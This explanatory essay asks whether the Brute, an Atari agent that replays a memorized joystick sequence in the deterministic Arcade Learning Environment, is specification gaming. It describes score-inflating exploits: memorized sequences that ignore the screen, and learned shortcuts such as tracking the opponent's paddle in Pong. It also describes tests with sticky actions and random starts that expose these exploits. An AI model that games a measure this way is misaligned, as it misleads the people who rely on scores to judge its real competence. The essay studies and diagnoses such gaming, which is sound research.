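# Whether Exploiting a Deterministic Environment Counts as Specification Gaming

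## A memorized sequence of joystick moves that scores well on Atari

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is software that lets computer programs play games for the Atari 2600, a home video console from 1977. Artificial intelligence researchers use it as a benchmark by having programs learn several dozen games and comparing their scores. In the original version, a game always began in the same state, and the same joystick moves always had the same result. A program could therefore find one long sequence of moves that scored well, store it, and play it back without looking at the screen. In 2015 the creators of the ALE described a program that does this, which they named the Brute. It outscored the best learning programs of the time on most of the games.

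In AI safety, specification gaming usually means behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses its point. It isn't obvious that the Brute's play qualifies, because the Brute made only joystick moves that any player could make, and the points it got were real. The answer depends on how the games and the algorithm work.

### An Atari game as a learning task

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2013) presented the ALE as a test of general competence across many games. The ALE is built on Stella, an open-source emulator, or program that imitates the Atari console's hardware on a modern computer. That hardware is simple, with 128 bytes of working memory and a screen of 160 by 210 pixels that updates 60 times a second. The joystick has nine positions and one button, which makes 18 possible actions, including doing nothing.

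The ALE presents each game as a problem for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step the agent picks an action and receives a new screen and a reward, usually the points gained since the previous frame. An episode is one playthrough, from the reset to the end of the game. In the 2013 experiments an episode also stopped after five minutes, or 18,000 frames, and the agent chose an action once every five frames, so a full-length episode had 3,600 choices.

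Agents are judged by their score per episode. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017), a review of how researchers had been using the benchmark, defines this score as the undiscounted sum of the rewards, so a point in the last second is worth as much as a point in the first. The sum does not depend on how the agent chose its actions.

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In the standard definition, a policy assigns a probability to every action in every state of the game. A closed-loop policy uses what the agent observes. For example, if the screen shows an enemy on the left, the agent moves right. An open-loop policy ignores observations and plays a sequence of actions fixed in advance, like a lawn sprinkler on a timer that runs even when it rains.

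Open-loop play was part of the ALE from the beginning. In 2013, Bellemare and colleagues included a baseline agent called Const, which repeats a single action for the whole episode, to show how many points a game awards without skilled play. They reported the best score that any one action could get. In Asterix this was 650 points, while a human beginner averaged 620 over five episodes and the best learning agent got 987. Repeating one action could therefore match a novice's score in at least one game.

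### Why the games repeat themselves

The Atari 2600 had no hardware source of randomness, but people who played it did not see the same game every time. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) explains how. Many games contained a pseudo-random number generator, a routine whose output looks random but follows entirely from its starting value. The cartridge fixed that value, so programmers had the routine advance once per frame, even during the title screen. A person takes an unpredictable fraction of a second to press the button, so the generator was in a different position each time play began. Other games took their randomness from the player's moves.

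Unlike a human player, a program can start on the same frame and press the same buttons at the same times in every episode, so the pseudo-random events also repeat. These games had seemed random because human players varied their inputs.

A recording also needed a single starting point to work. Resetting an emulator can leave different values in timers, registers and memory, and a recording that fits one starting configuration may fail in another. Machado and colleagues note that the ALE contains code to guarantee a unique starting state. They call an environment "reproducible" if it is deterministic, comes in episodes and always starts in the same state. The repetition that the Brute relies on was thus partly an accident of 1970s hardware and partly the result of deliberate work by the ALE's programmers.

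The games themselves have not changed. *Environments*, by the Farama Foundation, which now maintains the ALE, still describes them as entirely deterministic and warns that an agent can do very well by memorizing. By default, the software now randomly disturbs the agent's actions, but one of the two standard versions of each game leaves this off, so that version is still deterministic. The software is in active use, and the foundation's *ALE Release Notes* list a new release in May 2026.

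In a deterministic game with one starting state, an agent that ignores the screen and plays a fixed list of actions can score as high as any closed-loop policy, which chooses actions based on the screen. If the agent replays the actions from that policy's best episode, its first action has the same result as before, so its second action starts from the same state, and so on until the game ends with the same score.

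A little randomness is enough to make a memorized sequence of moves fail. Suppose a game shows an arrow 100 times, pointing left or right by the toss of a fair coin, and gives a point whenever the joystick matches the arrow. A player who looks at the arrows scores 100, but any fixed sequence scores 50 on average, so searching for a better sequence doesn't help.

A very good list of moves exists for every deterministic Atari game, but it is hard to find. With 18 actions at each of 3,600 choices, there are about 10^4,519 possible lists.

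### How the Brute finds its sequence

The Brute searches by playing the game repeatedly and storing the results in a tree. Machado and colleagues give the fullest description of it. Each node represents a history, which is the alternating sequence of actions and observations in the episode so far, starting with the first action. Rewards count as part of the observations. The root is the empty history just after the reset, and each node has one branch for each action.

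This is an odd way to represent a game. Two histories that differ in one early, irrelevant joystick move remain different nodes for the rest of the episode, even if the screens soon look identical. The tree doesn't record when different routes lead to the same situation, so the Brute can't apply what it learns on one branch to any other.

The observations in a history are also unnecessary when the game is deterministic, because the actions already determine them. Gym Retro is a later toolkit for training programs on old console games. The example version in its *Getting Started* guide builds up a sequence of button presses and "doesn't look at the screen at all".

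The first time the Brute takes an action at a node, it records the reward and the next node. One visit is enough, since a second would give the same result. In a game with randomness, a program would have to repeat the action many times to estimate the average reward. It would rarely be able to, because the probability of reaching a particular history shrinks exponentially with the history's length.

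At the end of the episode the Brute goes back along the path it has just played, from the last move to the first, and updates the value of each action on the way. For a deterministic game the rule is

$$\hat q(h,a) = r(h,a) + \max_b \hat q(h',b)$$

Here *h* is a history, *a* an action taken there, *r* the reward for it and *h'* the history that results, while *b* runs over the actions available at *h'*. The value *q̂* is the highest score the Brute has found from that point onward. After the final move, the second term is zero. An action the Brute has never tried has a value of minus infinity. The general rule also averages over possible outcomes and can shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but a deterministic game has one outcome per action, and Machado and colleagues set the discount factor to 1, which leaves later rewards at full weight. Since the Brute has collected every score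 that enters the calculation, *q̂* is a lower bound on the score that the best possible play would earn from that point.

In the next episode the Brute takes the action with the highest value at every node, replaying the best path it has found, except that it occasionally takes a random action instead. The probability of a random action falls with the number of visits to a node, so the opening moves gradually become more consistent. Machado and colleagues give two formulas for this probability, where *n* is the number of visits. The description of the algorithm gives 0.05/log(*n*+1), and the list of experimental settings gives 0.005/log(*n*+2). Under the second formula, with natural logarithms, a node with a hundred visits gets a random action about once in 900 passes. At that rate, most replays leave the path at some point over 3,600 choices.

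A deviation usually leads to a node that is new to the tree, where all 18 actions are tied at minus infinity. The Brute breaks ties at random, so it plays randomly for the rest of the episode. If the total score beats the old record, the Brute replays the new path from then on. If it doesn't, the old path still has the higher value and the Brute returns to it.

One example is a toy game that has two actions, Left and Fire, and ends after two moves. The Brute must choose at three nodes in the tree: the start, the node after an opening Left, and the node after an opening Fire.

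| Episode | Moves | Rewards | Value of Left at the start | Value of Fire at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left, Fire | 0, 10 | 10 | −∞ |
| 2 | Left, Left | 0, 0 | 10 | −∞ |
| 3 | Fire, Left | 5, 20 | 10 | 25 |

The first episode is random because the tree is empty. The Brute plays Left, which earns nothing, then Fire, which earns 10 points. Working backwards, it gives Fire a value of 10 at the node after Left, and Left a value of 0 + 10 = 10 at the start. In the second episode it starts to repeat these moves, but a random deviation changes the second one to Left, which earns nothing. The best value at that node is still 10, so Left's value at the start doesn't change. In the third episode a random deviation changes the first move to Fire, which earns 5 points and leads to a new node. There the Brute happens to pick Left and earns 20 more, so Fire at the start is worth 5 + 20 = 25.

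From the fourth episode on, the Brute replays Fire, then Left. It has never tried Fire twice in a row. If the second Fire were worth 100 points, the figure of 25 would be far too low, and only another random deviation could reveal the error.

Machado and colleagues explain why such a crude search succeeds even on games that last for thousands of moves. In most of these games, they say, purpose matters more than individual actions. A single wrong move seldom does much harm, so it works well to stay close to one promising path and vary it slightly.

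### What the Brute scored

*The Arcade Learning Environment*, a short 2015 update by Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues that has the same title as their original paper, reported the first results. The Brute scored higher than the best learning method on 45 of 55 games. The learners from the original paper used SARSA(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with several ways of encoding the screen or the console's memory. They trained for 5,000 episodes per game before evaluation.

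The Brute managed this without being able to return to a saved point in the middle of a game. It has to start again from the first frame every time. Bellemare and colleagues let their planning programs save and restore the emulator's state in 2013, so a planner could try thousands of continuations before each move. In their tests, it took about 15 seconds to choose each one. In Asterix, the better of the two planners scored 290,700 points, while the best learner scored 987.

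Memorizing does not win everywhere, despite the figure of 45 out of 55. Machado and colleagues ran the Brute again on five deterministic games, for 50 million frames each, against newer learners, and it won two and lost three. One of the newer learners was DQN, the neural network that had made Atari famous in machine learning by reaching human-level scores on many of the games. In Asterix the Brute averaged 6,909 points and DQN 3,501. In Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across a busy road, the Brute averaged 1.1 and DQN 32.2, probably because random play so rarely gets the chicken across that the search has nothing to build on. These averages come from episodes during learning, so they include replays spoiled by a random deviation, and the best single path in the tree may have scored much higher.

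Machado and colleagues, some of whom had developed the Brute, call it crude and describe it as an algorithm designed to exploit features of the original ALE. It improves one path through the game, and what it learns there doesn't help elsewhere, because if anything in the game differs from the recording, the Brute reaches a node of the tree it has never visited and can only press buttons at random. When Machado and colleagues later made the environment randomly repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, the Brute's scores fell sharply.

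One might reach three verdicts on the high score. It may be specification gaming, because the score rose without any improvement in the ability to play, which it was supposed to measure. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines such gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The high score may instead be a legitimate solution, because the task was to collect points in this game as it stood, and the sequence does so. Or it may be a sign of a badly designed benchmark, which gave a memorized sequence the same credit as skilled play.

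## Finding out whether a score depends on determinism

All three verdicts assume that the Brute's score came from the game repeating itself. We know it did, because the Brute's creators designed it to exploit that repetition. It is harder to tell with a neural network that has trained for millions of frames. The network receives the screen at every step, but it may have learned little more than which button comes next in an episode that always unfolds the same way. No score in a deterministic game can show whether it did.

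### The value of feedback

In a deterministic game with one starting state, the best fixed sequence of actions and the best closed-loop policy earn the same score. Replaying the actions from a policy's best episode earns that episode's score again, which is at least the policy's average even if the policy chooses partly at random. The best fixed sequence therefore does at least as well as the best closed-loop policy. It can't do better, because playing a fixed sequence is also a policy, one that ignores the screen.

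Randomness breaks only half of this argument. Moves that worked in one episode may meet different states in the next, so a recording may do worse than the policy that produced it. But a fixed sequence is still a policy, so it still can't beat the best closed-loop policy. The difference between the two is the value of feedback:

$$F = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid \pi] \;-\; \max_{a_1,\dots,a_T} \mathbb{E}[R \mid a_1,\dots,a_T]$$

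Here *R* is the score of an episode, *π* ranges over all policies, and *a*₁ to *a*ₜ ranges over all fixed sequences of moves. *F* is never negative and is zero in a deterministic game with one starting state.

A catching game shows how the gap arises. A thrower throws ten balls, each to the left or right. The player sees each ball leave the thrower's hand, moves to one side, and gets a point for every catch.

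| How the thrower chooses | Best player who watches | Best fixed sequence | Value of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same order in every game | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| At random, left four times in five | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| By tossing a fair coin | 10 | 5 | 5 |

In the second row, the best fixed sequence is to go left every time. In the third row, all fixed sequences are equally good, and each catches all ten balls about once in a thousand games. Randomness affects how well a memorized sequence does only when the best move depends on it. For example, if the thrower picked a different hat at random before each game, the game would be random in a sense, but a memorized sequence would do as well as before.

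A player who scores 10 in the first row may have watched every ball or none of them. Finding out which takes an experiment.

### Replaying the moves and disturbing the game

The simplest experiment is a replay. The experimenter records every action the agent sends during an episode, resets the game, and sends the same actions again, regardless of what the screen shows. If the score is the same, a player could have earned it in that episode without seeing the screen.

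Replaying an agent's moves tests whether the game is deterministic, but it doesn't show how the agent chose them. By the proof above, a replay in a deterministic game gets exactly the original score, whether DQN or a human expert made the moves.

To learn about the agent, the experimenter has to disturb the game slightly, so that it no longer repeats exactly, and see what happens to the score. This is most informative when the experimenter tests both the agent and a recording of its moves. In the catching game, suppose that the thrower keeps to the usual order but reverses one throw in ten at random. A player who watches still catches all ten balls, while a player who has memorized the order catches nine on average. If the agent keeps its score and the recording doesn't, the agent was reacting to what it saw. If both keep their scores, the moves didn't need the game to repeat exactly. If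 both scores collapse, the agent probably depended on the repetition, although the disturbance may also have made the game harder for any player.

That last possibility means that the choice of disturbance matters. In Q\*bert the player hops around a pyramid, and one hop over the edge costs a life. If the environment now and then replaces the agent's action with a random one, even a good player will sometimes go over. Machado and colleagues wanted a disturbance that wouldn't lower the score of an agent that doesn't rely on determinism. They chose sticky actions, which follow this rule:

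$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

At each frame *t*, the agent selects action *a*ₜ and the environment executes action *A*ₜ. With probability *ς*, the stickiness, the environment repeats the action it executed on the previous frame. Otherwise it executes *a*ₜ. Machado and colleagues set *ς* to 0.25.

Stickiness sometimes delays a change of action. At a stickiness of 0.25, 75% of changes take effect at once, 19% are one frame late, and 6% are later. An agent that chooses an action every five frames seldom loses one completely, because the environment draws again on each frame until the new action goes through, and all five draws fail only about once in a thousand choices. The agent can also reverse a decision. In Q\*bert, for example, it can release the joystick before its character reaches the edge,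 and the old move will probably stop in time. If the environment instead imposed a random delay, the old move would continue until the delay ended, whatever the agent did.

Even small delays can make a recording fail. Suppose a sequence has *k* changes of action that must each happen on an exact frame. Each does so with probability 0.75, so the whole sequence works with probability 0.75ᵏ. That is 5.6% for ten changes and 0.3% for twenty. A full-length Atari episode has up to 3,600 choices, so a recording of one will almost certainly fail even if only a small fraction of them need exact timing.

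The estimate depends heavily on how exact the timing has to be. If each change of action could be one frame late without harm, a sequence with ten changes would work 52% of the time and one with twenty would work 28% of the time. But in some games the player's moves feed the pseudo-random number generator, so a single late press may alter everything that follows. As Hausknecht and Stone point out, repeating the last action has no effect on a policy that takes the same action for the whole episode.

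### Agents that trained before the noise

Hausknecht and Stone applied the disturbance test to two trained agents, both neural networks produced by an evolutionary algorithm. Memorizing-NEAT had evolved on fully deterministic games, while randomized-NEAT had evolved on the same games with a random action replacing its choice 0.5% of the time. Randomized-NEAT scored lower in the undisturbed games but handled noise better, which made it a useful control. Hausknecht and Stone were looking for a kind of noise that would lower memorizing-NEAT's scores but not randomized-NEAT's.

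They ran both agents on 61 games with three kinds of noise. One was a random start, in which the agent did nothing for the first 0 to 499 frames (up to about eight seconds). This changed the memorizing agent's score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero both times. But it also greatly lowered the randomized agent's scores, so it did not distinguish the two agents.

The second kind had a fixed probability on each frame of replacing the agent's action with a random legal one. A probability of 0.005, or one frame in 200, was enough to wreck the memorizing agent's performance. Earlier researchers had commonly used a probability ten times as high. The third kind repeated the previous action with a fixed probability, as sticky actions do. It harmed the memorizing agent just as much and had very little effect on the randomized one.

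The direction of these results is clear, but their size is harder to judge because Hausknecht and Stone evaluated each agent once per game in each condition and published box plots of normalized scores without a table of points. The randomized agent had also trained with noise, so its resilience was expected. The experiment still tests whether a score depends on determinism, because the policies stayed the same and only the game changed. The memorizing agent's scores therefore fell because its policy depended on the undisturbed game.

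### Algorithms that train in the noise

In the later experiment by Machado and colleagues, unlike the earlier one, the agents learned with the noise from the beginning. The researchers repeated their five-game comparison of the Brute with newer learners, this time with a stickiness of 0.25. The newer learners were DQN and a version of SARSA(λ) that represents the screen by the relative positions of coloured blobs. The table gives the average score over the last 100 episodes of training, with the standard deviation between training runs in brackets. There were 24 runs for the Brute and SARSA(λ), and five for DQN, which takes more computation to train.

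| Algorithm | Game | Stickiness 0 | Stickiness 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute | Asterix | 6,909 (1,018) | 308 (31) |
| Brute | Beam Rider | 1,132 (178) | 428 (18) |
| Brute | Freeway | 1.1 (0.4) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| Brute | Seaquest | 621 (192) | 81 (7) |
| Brute | Space Invaders | 1,432 (226) | 148 (11) |
| SARSA(λ) | Asterix | 4,173 (872) | 3,411 (414) |
| SARSA(λ) | Beam Rider | 2,098 (508) | 1,851 (407) |
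| SARSA(λ) | Freeway | 32.1 (0.4) | 31.8 (0.3) |
| SARSA(λ) | Seaquest | 1,340 (245) | 1,204 (190) |
| SARSA(λ) | Space Invaders | 723 (86) | 583 (31) |
| DQN | Asterix | 3,501 (420) | 3,123 (96) |
| DQN | Beam Rider | 4,687 (704) | 4,552 (849) |
| DQN | Freeway | 32.2 (0.1) | 31.6 (0.7) |
| DQN | Seaquest | 1,397 (215) | 1,431 (162) |
| DQN | Space Invaders | 673 (18) | 687 (37) |

With noise, the Brute lost at least 60% of its score in every game, while SARSA(λ) lost at most 20% in any game. DQN lost 11% in Asterix and less in Beam Rider and Freeway, and it scored slightly higher in the other two games.

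With sticky actions, the Brute scored barely higher than a player pressing buttons at random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) reports that random play, under slightly different settings, scored 138 points in Space Invaders, 70 in Seaquest, 219 in Asterix and none in Freeway.

With sticky actions, the same move from the same point can lead to different screens, but the Brute's tree treats the result of a single visit as certain. The Brute therefore treats a path that once scored well by luck as one that always scores well. When it tries to repeat that path, some move soon takes effect late and throws it off.

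The table shows that the Brute can't learn a good policy in a noisy game. It doesn't directly show how well a sequence the Brute found in the deterministic game would do if replayed with sticky actions, although the arithmetic above suggests that it would do badly too.

The same caution applies to DQN, because the network that scored 687 in Space Invaders with noise isn't the one that scored 673 without it. The comparison shows that DQN doesn't need determinism to learn. But a network trained without noise might still have come to depend on determinism, and retraining with noise would hide that.

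Even at the end of training, both DQN and SARSA(λ) chose a random action one time in a hundred, or about 36 times in a full-length episode, and the scores come from those same episodes. The learners therefore faced some noise even at a stickiness of zero, and a policy that needed every frame to match a recording would probably not have scored well.

Sticky actions can affect even agents that watch the screen. In *Dopamine*, which presents a software framework for training game-playing agents, Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) compared DQN and three of its successors in Space Invaders and Seaquest. They first used the settings from the original publications, which had no sticky actions, and then shared settings that included them. The scale of the scores changed, which Castro and colleagues attributed mostly to sticky actions. In Seaquest the order of the agents also changed, with C51 far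 ahead under the published settings and IQN leading under the shared ones.

Several other settings changed at the same time, such as whether losing a life ends an episode, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sticky actions. Machado and colleagues had found that sticky actions had little effect on learning agents. Across 60 games, DQN and SARSA(λ) fell below earlier published results only in Breakout, Gopher and Pong. In Breakout and Pong the player has to meet a moving ball, so acting a few frames late can lower the score even for a player who sees the ball clearly. A moderate drop under sticky actions is therefore weak evidence that an agent relied on determinism, while a drop to the level of random play, as in the Brute's case, is strong evidence.

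### Why random starts are not enough

A less intrusive approach is to randomize only the start of the game. The agent may do nothing for a random number of frames, or the experimenter may start it from a random position in a human player's game. After that, every move has its usual effect. According to Machado and colleagues, a drawback of both methods is that algorithms like the Brute still perform well.

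In the catching game, for example, suppose the thrower knows two orders, one starting with a throw to the left and the other with a throw to the right, and picks one at random before each game. No fixed sequence of moves catches all ten balls in both orders. But a player who watches the first throw knows which order is coming and can catch the other nine blindfolded.

The Brute can do the same because the histories in its tree include observations. Different starts end up on different branches as soon as the screens differ, and each branch is as deterministic as before. If there are 31 possible starts, the Brute has to find 31 good paths instead of one, which takes a longer search but no change to the algorithm. Some games don't even require the longer search. Machado and colleagues note that waiting at the start has no effect in Freeway. They also mention a bug in Q\*bert that an agent can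 exploit with a perfectly timed sequence of actions, and such a sequence is still possible after a random start.

This seems to conflict with Hausknecht and Stone's finding that random starts disrupted their memorizing agent, but that agent had trained from only one start. An agent that trains from many starts could memorize a continuation for each. Random starts can therefore expose a finished policy that has memorized only one opening, but they don't stop an algorithm from memorizing.

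### Open-loop play that does not need determinism

"Open-loop" describes how a policy chooses its actions, while "determinism-reliant" describes what happens to its score when the game stops repeating exactly. The Brute's sequence is both, but a policy can be one without the other. The policy that repeats one action throughout is open-loop, but sticky actions don't affect it. The player who watches one throw and then plays from memory isn't open-loop, but that player's score still collapses if the later throws vary.

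A more useful example comes from robotics. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, made simulated robots walk, hop and swim without letting the policy see anything. Each joint follows a wave:

$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + b_i$$

Here *q*ᵢ is the position that joint *i* should take at time *t*, *a*ᵢ is the size of the swing, *b*ᵢ its centre, and *φ*ᵢ its timing relative to the other joints. The phase *θ*ᵢ advances at one speed while the wave is above its midpoint and at another while it is below. An optimizer tries values for these parameters and keeps those that earn a high total reward. Once the optimizer has chosen them, a computer could calculate every joint position before the robot takes its first step.

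Across five standard tasks, the waves did about as well as PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, but worse than SAC, the strongest algorithm tested. On the task of making a two-legged cheetah run, the waves scored 2,400 and SAC scored 10,538. On the swimming task the waves scored higher, with 356 against 240. Waves with a dozen or so parameters are a tiny part of all the movement sequences a robot could follow, so the gap on the cheetah task doesn't measure the value of feedback.

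Raffin and colleagues then disturbed the simulations. Sensor noise didn't affect the waves, which use no sensors. Random pushes, about 50 per episode, lowered their scores, and a robot controlled by them can't recover from a fall.

The most telling test came when Raffin and colleagues transferred policies from simulation to a real cat-sized, four-legged robot without further training. The wave policy, which had no feedback, slowed from 0.55 metres per second in simulation to 0.36 on the robot, still the fastest walk on record for that machine. SAC, which received the joint positions and velocities throughout, fell from 0.81 to 0.04. It had learned rapid, jerky commands that worked in the simulator but barely moved the real robot. Despite its feedback, SAC depended far more than the wave policy on the exact environment it had trained in.

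The example is limited because it still involves feedback at a lower level. The waves set only the target positions of the joints, and a simple controller then reads the actual positions and computes the forces needed. Raffin and colleagues count this controller as part of the environment because real robots usually come with one. Whether a policy is open-loop can therefore depend on where one draws the line between the agent and the environment.

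If corrupting what an agent observes lowers its score, the agent was using that information, but the task may not require it. When Raffin and colleagues added noise to a single sensor, SAC's score dropped quickly. But a copy of SAC trained with that noise learned to ignore the sensor and did well without it.

### A disputed case

It can be hard to tell from published results what an agent relied on. In *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari*, Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015) evolved neural networks to play six games and varied how long each action lasted. The networks chose a new action on every frame, or held each one for 20, 60 or 180 further frames. At the longest setting, the agent chose an action only once every three seconds.

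The agents did best in some games with long pauses, skipping 180 frames in Seaquest and 60 in Space Invaders. They averaged 1,912 points in Space Invaders, compared with 1,481 for an earlier evolved agent and 581 for an early version of DQN. They did worse with long pauses in Pong and Breakout, and in Breakout the longest pause always led to a score of zero.

Machado and colleagues cite this work, together with the first report on the Brute, as evidence that agents can reach top scores by memorizing actions and ignoring what they perceive. Braylan and colleagues never mention memorization. They say a network that acts less often doesn't have to learn what to do in the skipped frames, so it can learn to connect events that are further apart. They also think long actions take the agents to a wider range of situations during evolution. In Space Invaders, long actions may also help because the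 lasers are invisible on some frames, and an agent that commits to an action while it can see them won't be misled.

Both readings have some merit. The games were deterministic, and the score for a run was the highest total any agent reached in a single episode, so nothing penalized a sequence that worked only once. Braylan and colleagues cut episodes off at 50,000 frames. With 180 skipped frames, that leaves fewer than 280 decisions to get right, rather than thousands.

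But the networks can't have ignored the screen entirely. They received the positions of objects as input, and they were feedforward, so they had no memory of earlier steps. Without input, such a network would give the same output every time. To play a varied sequence, it has to respond to what is on the screen, even if it has only learned a response to each of the few hundred screens in one particular episode. The agents were therefore not open-loop like the Brute, but they may still have been determinism-reliant. Running the finished networks with sticky actions would have largely settled this, but Braylan and colleagues didn't test them with noise.

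### Passing the noise test with a shortcut

An agent can also pass the test while playing in a way nobody expected. In the Atari version of Pong, the computer's paddle moves up if the ball is above it and down if the ball is below, so its height is a good guide to the height of the ball. Delfosse and colleagues report that learning agents use the computer's paddle to decide where to move their own.

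These agents had trained for 200 million frames with a stickiness of 0.25, so they could not have memorized a sequence. To expose the shortcut, Delfosse and colleagues edited the game's memory so that the opponent's paddle stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, without changing how the ball behaves. In Pong the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's and runs from −21 to 21. DQN's score fell from 19 to −15, and PPO's from 18 to −15. Human players with 10 to 15 minutes of practice went from −15 to −12, so the change didn't make the game harder for them.

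However, the humans played poorly, so their scores don't show how the change would affect someone who had mastered the game. A frozen paddle is also unfamiliar to the networks, which alone might explain part of the drop. But the size of the drop varied between agents. IMPALA, another learning algorithm, went from 9 to 6, which is within the margin of error. A version of PPO that received the objects as simplified images went from 19 to 17, while one that received them as a list of positions, sizes and types went from 19 to −20.

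Maps of which parts of the screen influence an agent don't reveal the shortcut either, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of an agent that follows the ball. Sticky actions don't reveal it because they change the timing of the agent's moves but leave the opponent's paddle following the ball exactly as before.

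## Working out what the Atari task was meant to be

A disturbance test can show that a score depended on the game repeating itself. To judge whether this matters for the Brute's sequence, we also need to know what the task was. A pianist who plays a memorized piece has done what a recital requires, but the same performance would be worthless as a test of sight-reading.

The stated objective is what the agent is scored on, which on Atari is the number of points in an episode. The intended task is what the people who set that objective wanted to achieve or measure. Nobody wrote it down in one sentence, so it has to be reconstructed from the papers, the software and the games. Three versions are plausible.

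| Possible intended task | What success would look like | Does a memorized sequence succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| The highest score on this cartridge from this start | Many points in one episode | Yes, if the score is high |
| Skilled play of the game as people meet it | Good scores across the varied games a person would face | Only if the game never varies |
| Evidence of general learning ability | A program that learns many games by methods that would work elsewhere | Not by itself |

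### Points as the goal

In 2013, Bellemare and colleagues wrote that the agent's goal in all games is to maximize its score. That goal doesn't require the agent to look at the screen or cope with a different start. The design of the ALE software is consistent with it. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) explains that the ALE treats the emulator almost entirely as a black box. It sends in the agent's moves, reads the screen, and reads two memory addresses, one for the score and one for the number of lives left. It therefore cannot distinguish good play from lucky or memorized play.

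For some research, the task is to get the highest score from a known position. Bellemare and colleagues also offered the ALE as a tool for studying planning, and a planner that saves and restores the game relies on the same actions producing the same result each time. The designers provided the ability to save and restore on purpose, so a planner that uses it isn't exploiting anything.

But the researchers' goal can differ from the goal they state for the agent. In an exam, a student tries to get marks, while the examiner wants to find out what the student knows. Machado and colleagues draw this distinction for Atari. They call the score a natural measure of performance but warn that it is "not necessarily an indicator of AI progress". In some games, they say, an agent can get the most points by circling through a series of small rewards and ignoring what human players would consider the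 main goal. Three of the four people who introduced the ALE in 2013 co-wrote this warning.

The way researchers train their agents also suggests that points were a means to something else. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) describes how the creators of DQN limited every reward to between −1 and 1, so the agent could not tell a gain of one point from a gain of a thousand. Scores vary widely between games, and the limit let them use the same settings, such as the learning rate, for every game. They were willing to distort each game's score to get a single method that worked on many games, which would be a strange choice if they only wanted the highest score on a particular one. However, this is evidence about the people who used the ALE, not those who built it.

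### The game as people meet it

The ALE's creators did not design the games, and they saw this as an advantage. Machado and colleagues give three reasons for using Atari games. The games are varied, they are interesting and challenging for humans, and they are free of experimenter's bias because an independent party developed them. In the 2015 abstract, Bellemare and colleagues describe each game as "designed to be a challenge for human players". If the ALE's challenges came from the games' makers, then the challenge those makers had in mind may help show what the Atari task was meant to be.

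Their use of random numbers gives a clue. Hausknecht and Stone report that Atari programmers commonly used a linear feedback shift register, which is a row of bits that moves along one place at each step. The bit at the end drops off, and a simple rule computes a new bit for the front from some of the old ones. In a toy version with three bits, the new bit is 1 if the last two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Starting from 001, the register goes through

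$$001 \to 100 \to 010 \to 101 \to 110 \to 111 \to 011 \to 001$$

and then repeats. Suppose the cartridge always starts the register at 001 and moves it on one step per frame while the title screen is showing. A person who presses the button after two frames begins the game at 010, and one who presses it after five begins at 111. At 60 frames a second, people can't reliably choose between the two.

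In Adventure, as Hausknecht and Stone mention, the random numbers control a bat that steals items and hides them around the game world. In River Raid, they make the enemies' movements harder to predict. Hobbyists who write new games for the console have used the same trick. A contributor to the forum thread *games that include randomness*, begun by Random Terrain (2003), gives the example of the maze games Skeleton and Skeleton+, which use the register to determine whether the computer's character turns at a branch.

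The only reason to keep a random number generator running behind a title screen is to make one playthrough differ from the next. The makers of games that do this evidently wanted variety and counted on the player's delay in starting to provide it. Giacobbe and colleagues say that many Atari games use variations in human response time to differentiate runs. Castro, by contrast, describes the console and its emulator as deterministic by design, and says that making the agent wait a random time at the start "does step away from the original design".

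These descriptions are about different things. Castro is right about the hardware, but a person with a joystick played the games on it. A random delay at the start restores the unpredictability that the programmers of a game like River Raid took for granted, but if a game has no random events, even a human player could learn it by heart, and the delay adds unpredictability that was never there.

It is less clear that the makers objected to players who got around the variety. In *do emulators nullify randomization routines*, a thread on the AtariAge forum, a contributor who appears to have written a maze game says that players usually spend between 5 and 20 seconds on the title screen, which gives hundreds of possible games. Someone who starts within the first tenth of a second could avoid that variety, but the contributor writes, "I'm not going to stop them". The repetition affected only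 the first maze after the console was switched on. This is one hobbyist's view and may not be typical of the professionals who wrote the original games, but it shows that a programmer can want variety without forbidding players to avoid it.

Some human players also try to remove the randomness. *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses a later console, the Game Boy, on which the player's button presses influence the random number generator, so the game responds identically to identical play. Speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, commonly exploit this. A trained agent could do the same, for example by entering a sequence of buttons that lets it meet a strong Pokémon and catch it on the first try. "The game as people meet it" therefore has to mean the game as ordinary players meet it, because controlling the random numbers is part of a speedrunner's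 skill.

The ALE also doesn't reproduce ordinary play closely. Castro points out that people originally played Pong and Breakout with a paddle, a dial that turns smoothly, while the ALE gives the agent separate left and right moves. Most software libraries also remove joystick positions that have no effect in a particular game. Castro notes that such choices can make a game harder or easier than its makers intended. Bellemare and colleagues also observed that people often play without trying to maximize their score. The ALE's creators chose these games partly because they challenge people, but they don't seem to have tried to recreate the conditions of human play.

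### Evidence of general learning ability

The ALE's creators were most explicit about wanting to test general ability. In 2013 Bellemare and colleagues presented the ALE as a way to evaluate general competency, and in 2015 they described its purpose as evaluating "general, domain-independent AI technology". Their method matched this aim. They divided the games into a training set and a test set, adjusted their algorithms' settings on the training games only, and ran them on the test games. Machado and colleagues add that an agent is expected to do well in as many games as possible without information about any particular one.

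This division guards against mistaking a method that suits a few familiar games for one that works in general. It would make little sense if the aim were to get the highest score on each game, because the best way to do that is to adjust the algorithm for each game separately.

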